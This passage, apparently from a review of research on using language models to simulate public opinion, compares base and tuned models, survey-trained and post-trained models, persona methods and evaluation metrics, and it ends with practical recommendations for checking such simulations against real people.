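| AI | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.237 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

Life stories reduced Llama's error by 3 to 11 percent but increased Mixtral's on two of the three surveys. Both models remained far from the human level. When the researchers assigned stories to respondents at random instead of matching them, Llama's error on the food and medicine survey rose to 0.270, higher than with short biographies.

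*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single request with an interview. A base model answered open-ended questions from an American oral history project one at a time, with all its earlier answers in the prompt. A tuned model checked each answer and rejected any that contradicted earlier ones, as when a speaker who grew up in California later claimed to have always lived elsewhere. It also rejected answers containing stray computer code or audio credits. The researchers collected about 40,000 interviews, averaging about 2,500 tokens each.

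One test of the personas measured how Democrats and Republicans see each other. In a Pew survey, Democrats rated their own party's members 1.63 points higher than Republicans did on traits such as morality and intelligence. When Mistral Small, a base model, was given only demographic questions and answers, its simulated partisans differed by 0.05 points. The gap grew to 1.00 with the earlier life stories and 1.02 with the interviews. Mixtral came closest among the base models, with a gap of 1.26. Base models with long interviews can reproduce much of the hostility between the parties, but they still understate it.

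The researchers also tried GPT-4o, a tuned model, with a different method in which simulated experts analyze the life story before the model answers. Its gap was also 1.26, but its answers varied much less. This shows up in *Cohen's d*, a measure of effect size:

d = gap / standard deviation

Dividing each gap by its d gives a standard deviation of about 0.74 for people, 0.35 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for Mixtral. GPT-4o's standard deviation was less than half that of people, while Mixtral's was about a quarter larger. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B also exceeded the human figure by about a quarter, close to the excess that Ziaei found on the World Values Survey. The methods differed as well as the models, so post-training may not explain all of GPT-4o's missing variation.

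Filtering out inconsistent interviews reduced Mistral Small's error by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans on a test of how partisans think the other side sees them. A tuned model used as a filter could remove opinions it classifies as objectionable, but the researchers instructed it to judge only consistency and relevance. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) has since used the same interview questions to create simulated Democrats and Republicans for research on groups.

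### Access to base models

These methods need a base model, and companies rarely release the base versions of their best models. Moon and colleagues point out that every tuned model starts as a base model, so a company only has to keep the earlier copy. Companies have reason to be careful with base models, which haven't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but they could let approved researchers send prompts to these models without releasing the parameters. OpenAI once offered GPT-3 to customers this way.

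Researchers can download smaller base models, including Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which Kang, Moon and colleagues used. The training text for these models is unpublished, so outsiders can't check how much assistant writing it contains.

Olmo 3 is easier to check because the Allen Institute for AI published its training data and intermediate versions of the model. A researcher can use a version saved before midtraining, the stage at which the developers added instruction data. That version will be worse at some tasks, and its training data may still include web pages written by chatbots, but it avoids a known source of assistant text. Running the same simulation on versions from before and after midtraining would show whether the added data changed the simulated people.

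### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also train a model to predict how a group answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, used 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups of Americans. For each question and group, the model assigned a probability to every answer, and training reduced

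loss = Σ p_H(y) × log(p_H(y) / p_M(y))

where p_H(y) is the share of people in the group who gave answer y and p_M(y) is the model's probability for it. If a group splits 60/40, a model that predicts 60/40 has a loss of 0, while one that predicts 90/10 has a loss of about 0.31. Unlike a reward for choosing the most common answer, this loss penalizes a model for being too certain.

The researchers tested Llama 3 70B on Pew surveys that it had not trained on and on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one from 0.138 to 0.094 on the Pew questions and from 0.160 to 0.096 on the General Social Survey. Resampling the human respondents gave a distance of about 0.03, so training closed 41 to 50 percent of the gap to that level. The researchers estimated that a smaller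 model, Mistral 7B, would need 25 times as much survey data to reach 0.07.

Training Llama 2 7B on the full distribution of each group's answers reduced the distance on the Pew questions from 0.173 to 0.106. Training on only each group's most common answer reduced it only to 0.163. Repeating each answer in proportion to its popularity worked almost as well as using the full distribution, reducing the distance to 0.107.

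Suh and colleagues also trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Before survey training, it was much worse than the base version, at 0.308 against 0.173. After training, the two were almost equal on the Pew questions, at 0.109 and 0.106, but the chat version was still worse on the General Social Survey, at 0.148 against 0.121. Survey training may therefore hide the effects of earlier post-training on familiar kinds of question without removing them elsewhere, although the evidence comes from only one small model.

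*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on the World Values Survey. It scored similarity to each country's answers on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The tuned version of Llama 3 8B improved from 0.613 to 0.823 on average, overtaking the base version, which improved from 0.765 to 0.812.

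When the researchers replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.786, so more than four fifths of this improvement came from learning how people spread their answers in general rather than in each country. In one group of medium-income countries, the model also did much better on familiar questions (0.890) than on new ones (0.784). Its predictions varied less between countries than people's answers did, and Cao and colleagues caution against using such models to simulate survey distributions today.

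A model can also learn from individual answers. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.9 million responses from 210 American experiments and further trained already tuned models to predict each participant's response. On 40 experiments left out of training, the distance between predicted and actual responses fell from 0.205 to 0.151 for Qwen2.5 14B. A uniform guess had a distance of 0.203, so the model was no better than guessing before this training.

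The same training made predictions for individuals less accurate, lowering the score from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. Training with DPO on pairs of different people's answers raised it to 74.0 percent, but here too, higher accuracy for individuals came with a less realistic spread of answers (a larger distance of 0.181).

The largest gain came when Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on some versions of an experiment and tested it on others. The model's distance fell from 0.219 to 0.063, less than the 0.090 they got by resampling the participants. This could help a researcher who has tested ten campaign messages on real people and wants to predict the effect of an eleventh. But if the messages hardly change anyone's mind, the average answers to the first ten would also predict the eleventh well, so the model should have to predict better than that average.

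A model that matches people's answers to each question separately may still combine opinions in unlikely ways, so *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) aims to generate coherent sets of answers.

### From surveys to social media polls

Training on surveys may not help models predict opinions expressed elsewhere. *MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2026) tested 15 models on 3,918 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, half of them machine translations of the other half. The models predicted each option's share of the vote. In the table, a perfect match scores 1 and guessing equal shares for every option scores 0.701.

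| Model | General-purpose tuned version | Base version trained on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.782 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that specializing in surveys makes models worse at predicting opinion on social media. Their comparison can't establish this, because the survey-trained models, which came from Suh and colleagues, started from base models, while the general-purpose ones had been through post-training. The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and a complete data file. General-purpose tuned models can produce these, but Suh and colleagues had trained their models only to choose an answer letter. A fairer test would compare each base model before and after survey training, using the probabilities of the answer letters in both cases.

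The result is still a useful warning for anyone applying a survey-trained model to a forum. Voters in a Reddit poll chose to visit the site and answer the question, so they differ from a random sample of adults. The researchers also removed polls that a classifier scored as fairly toxic, so a good score here is little evidence of how well a model handles the site's most hostile arguments. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 0.892, which fits the earlier finding that tuned models are often good at estimating percentages.

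### Training on posts

To simulate what people write, researchers can train a model on posts instead of survey answers. The earlier study of Spanish news replies showed that the effects of this training can vary greatly between models, even with the same data. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects a whole simulated network. They sorted social media users into 25 types by their posts and likes, then trained a version of each of four models for every type.

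The researchers ran 595 simulations with 64 to 4,096 users. In each, users read and replied to posts and regularly answered a divisive survey question. To measure the effect of training, they compared the 25 trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B with the original tuned model, which received a short prompt and a personality description.

The original model's simulated users began by agreeing completely on two of the three survey questions and almost completely on the third. A classifier distinguished their threads from human ones with 99.99 percent accuracy. With the trained versions, its accuracy fell to 95.3 percent, and the simulated users changed their answers almost four times as often (a rate of 0.210 against 0.057). Disagreement at the start probably explains part of this increase, since people who all agree have little reason to change their minds.

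The researchers had no human data on how opinions change in such a network, so they don't claim that more change is more realistic. The comparison also replaces one model with 25, which would increase disagreement even if each model imitated its users poorly. Giving all the simulated users one model trained on the combined posts would help separate the effect of training on posts from the effect of using many models.

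Starting from a base model did not guarantee humanlike text. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B both started as base models, but after their training the classifier was right 94.7 percent of the time on Llama's text and 99.5 percent on Gemma's. When the prompt showed simulated users their own survey answers, they tended to write about nothing else, and the classifier's average accuracy rose from 94.3 to 98.4 percent. Researchers who survey simulated users should therefore keep the answers out of the conversation.

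The choice of training posts affects the tone of a model's output. In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) trained GPT-3.5, a tuned model, on fewer than 3,000 Twitter replies to members of the US Congress and about 1,400 posts from Change My View, a moderated Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The table shows average toxicity scores from the Perspective classifier.

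| Source of posts | People | GPT-3.5 shown a few examples | GPT-3.5 trained on posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.194 | 0.082 | 0.180 |
| Reddit | 0.180 | 0.064 | 0.210 |

Examples in the prompt left the model much too polite, while training brought it close to the human average on Twitter and slightly above it on Reddit. A few thousand posts evidently undid much of the assistant's politeness. Churina and Jaidka treat this as a risk because they want to build tools that support constructive debate, but someone simulating an angry forum would want the same result.

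The model trained on Twitter users' posts was about as toxic as those users, but its text seemed more curious. Perspective also scores curiosity, and the average was 0.506 for the model and 0.318 for the users.

### Training a model to set out more views

A reader who wants a briefing doesn't need simulated users, only an answer that includes the main positions. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small tuned models to provide one without a special request. For each situation they had a list of reference views, and their reward was

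reward = a × coverage + b × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of reference views that appear in the answer, according to a text-similarity model. Uniqueness is the share of the answer's views that are distinct from each other. The format term rewards a consistent layout. If an answer contains three of five reference views with no repetition, its coverage is 0.6 and its uniqueness is 1. Adding a reworded copy of one view leaves coverage at 0.6 but lowers uniqueness to 0.75. Coverage had five times the weight of uniqueness. When the researchers left uniqueness out, the model's answers kept getting longer during training.

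On the researchers' own test, Qwen2.5 3B scored 27.2 before training, when explicitly asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without being asked. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 when asked. The gain was much smaller on an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, where Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.326 to 0.359. The best of the trained models, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.428 there, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.441.

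The difference may be partly because a tuned model wrote the reference views for training, although people then reviewed them. The reward could therefore train a small model to reproduce the views that a larger model lists. If that list omits some renters' reasons for opposing rent caps, an answer gets no coverage credit for including them. The reward would be a better guide to missing views if it used reasons that people wrote themselves, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues' participants did.

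An earlier method, *modular pluralism*, trains several models on text from different communities and has another model combine or choose between their answers. It matched GPT-5.4 in Fu and colleagues' test of coverage, with a score of 39.2. But when Suh and colleagues used it to predict survey distributions, it did worse than a uniform guess, with an error of 0.285 compared with 0.178. A method that is good at collecting arguments can therefore still be bad at estimating how many people accept them.

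### Models of a single period

Another way to avoid assistant writing is to train on text from before chatbots existed. In December 2025, researchers in Zurich and Cologne announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch on historical text. The training text for each version ends at a particular year, from 1913 to 1946. The researchers wanted the models to hold a conversation but keep the judgments they had learned from the old text, so they tried to limit the influence of chat training.

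Such a model could help a historian explore how writers discussed an election before they knew who had won. It would also reproduce the racism and sexism of its sources, which a modern assistant would usually soften or condemn. But it would represent only people whose writing was published, preserved and digitized, which leaves out most of the public. Modern introductions to old books and wrongly dated scans can also introduce later ideas into its training data.

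Checking a model of 1913 against public opinion is nearly impossible because regular national polling began only in the 1930s. Researchers could check the later versions against early Gallup polls, although these underrepresented women and Black Americans. Letters and diaries left out of training would provide another test, especially if their authors had never published anything.

### Matching the model to the purpose

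| Purpose | Model to try first | Main evidence | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a balanced summary | A strong tuned model, asked explicitly for several views | GPT-5.4 led the outside benchmark in Fu and colleagues' study | Ask people on each side whether the summary represents them |
| Forecasting poll results | A tuned model asked for percentages, or a model trained on survey distributions | Grief-Albert and colleagues on estimation; Suh and colleagues on survey training | Record the forecast before a new poll, then compare it with the result |
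| Simulating a debate | A base model with long interviews, or a model trained on posts from similar debates | Kang, Moon and colleagues on partisan attitudes; Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues on posts | Compare positions, tone and replies with real threads kept out of training |
| Studying abuse | Real posts, supplemented by a model trained on them | Churina and Jaidka on toxicity; the study of Spanish news replies | Have people label real and generated posts without knowing which are which |

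The evidence is strongest for forecasting, because researchers can compare a predicted percentage directly with a survey. Even so, they should require the forecast to be more accurate than both a uniform guess and the previous poll on the same question. For a new question, they can poll a small random sample and check whether the model's estimate or the small sample's result is closer to the result of a larger poll.

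When a language model summarizes public debate, the people who check the summary should include some who hold unpopular views. They should write down their reasons for those views before reading the summary. Otherwise they may approve a fluent summary without noticing that it omits their main argument.

The case for using base models to simulate debates is weaker because it rests mostly on survey answers and short replies. One promising approach is to take the number of people on each side from a real survey and use a base model only to write what they say. To test this, the researcher could give the model the first half of some real threads, let it finish them, and compare its endings with the real ones. The comparison should include how often people change the subject, how much each person's tone varies and how often a hostile post gets a hostile reply, since a simulation could match the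 opening positions and still get all three wrong.

Studies of abuse need the most human data, because a model trained on posts can still be far too mild or can become more hateful than the public. Researchers need to check the overall rate of abuse in the generated posts and look for the errors described earlier, such as abuse that appears under the wrong news stories or comes from too few users. Labelers should include members of the targeted groups. If the generated posts fail these checks, a smaller set of real posts is better.
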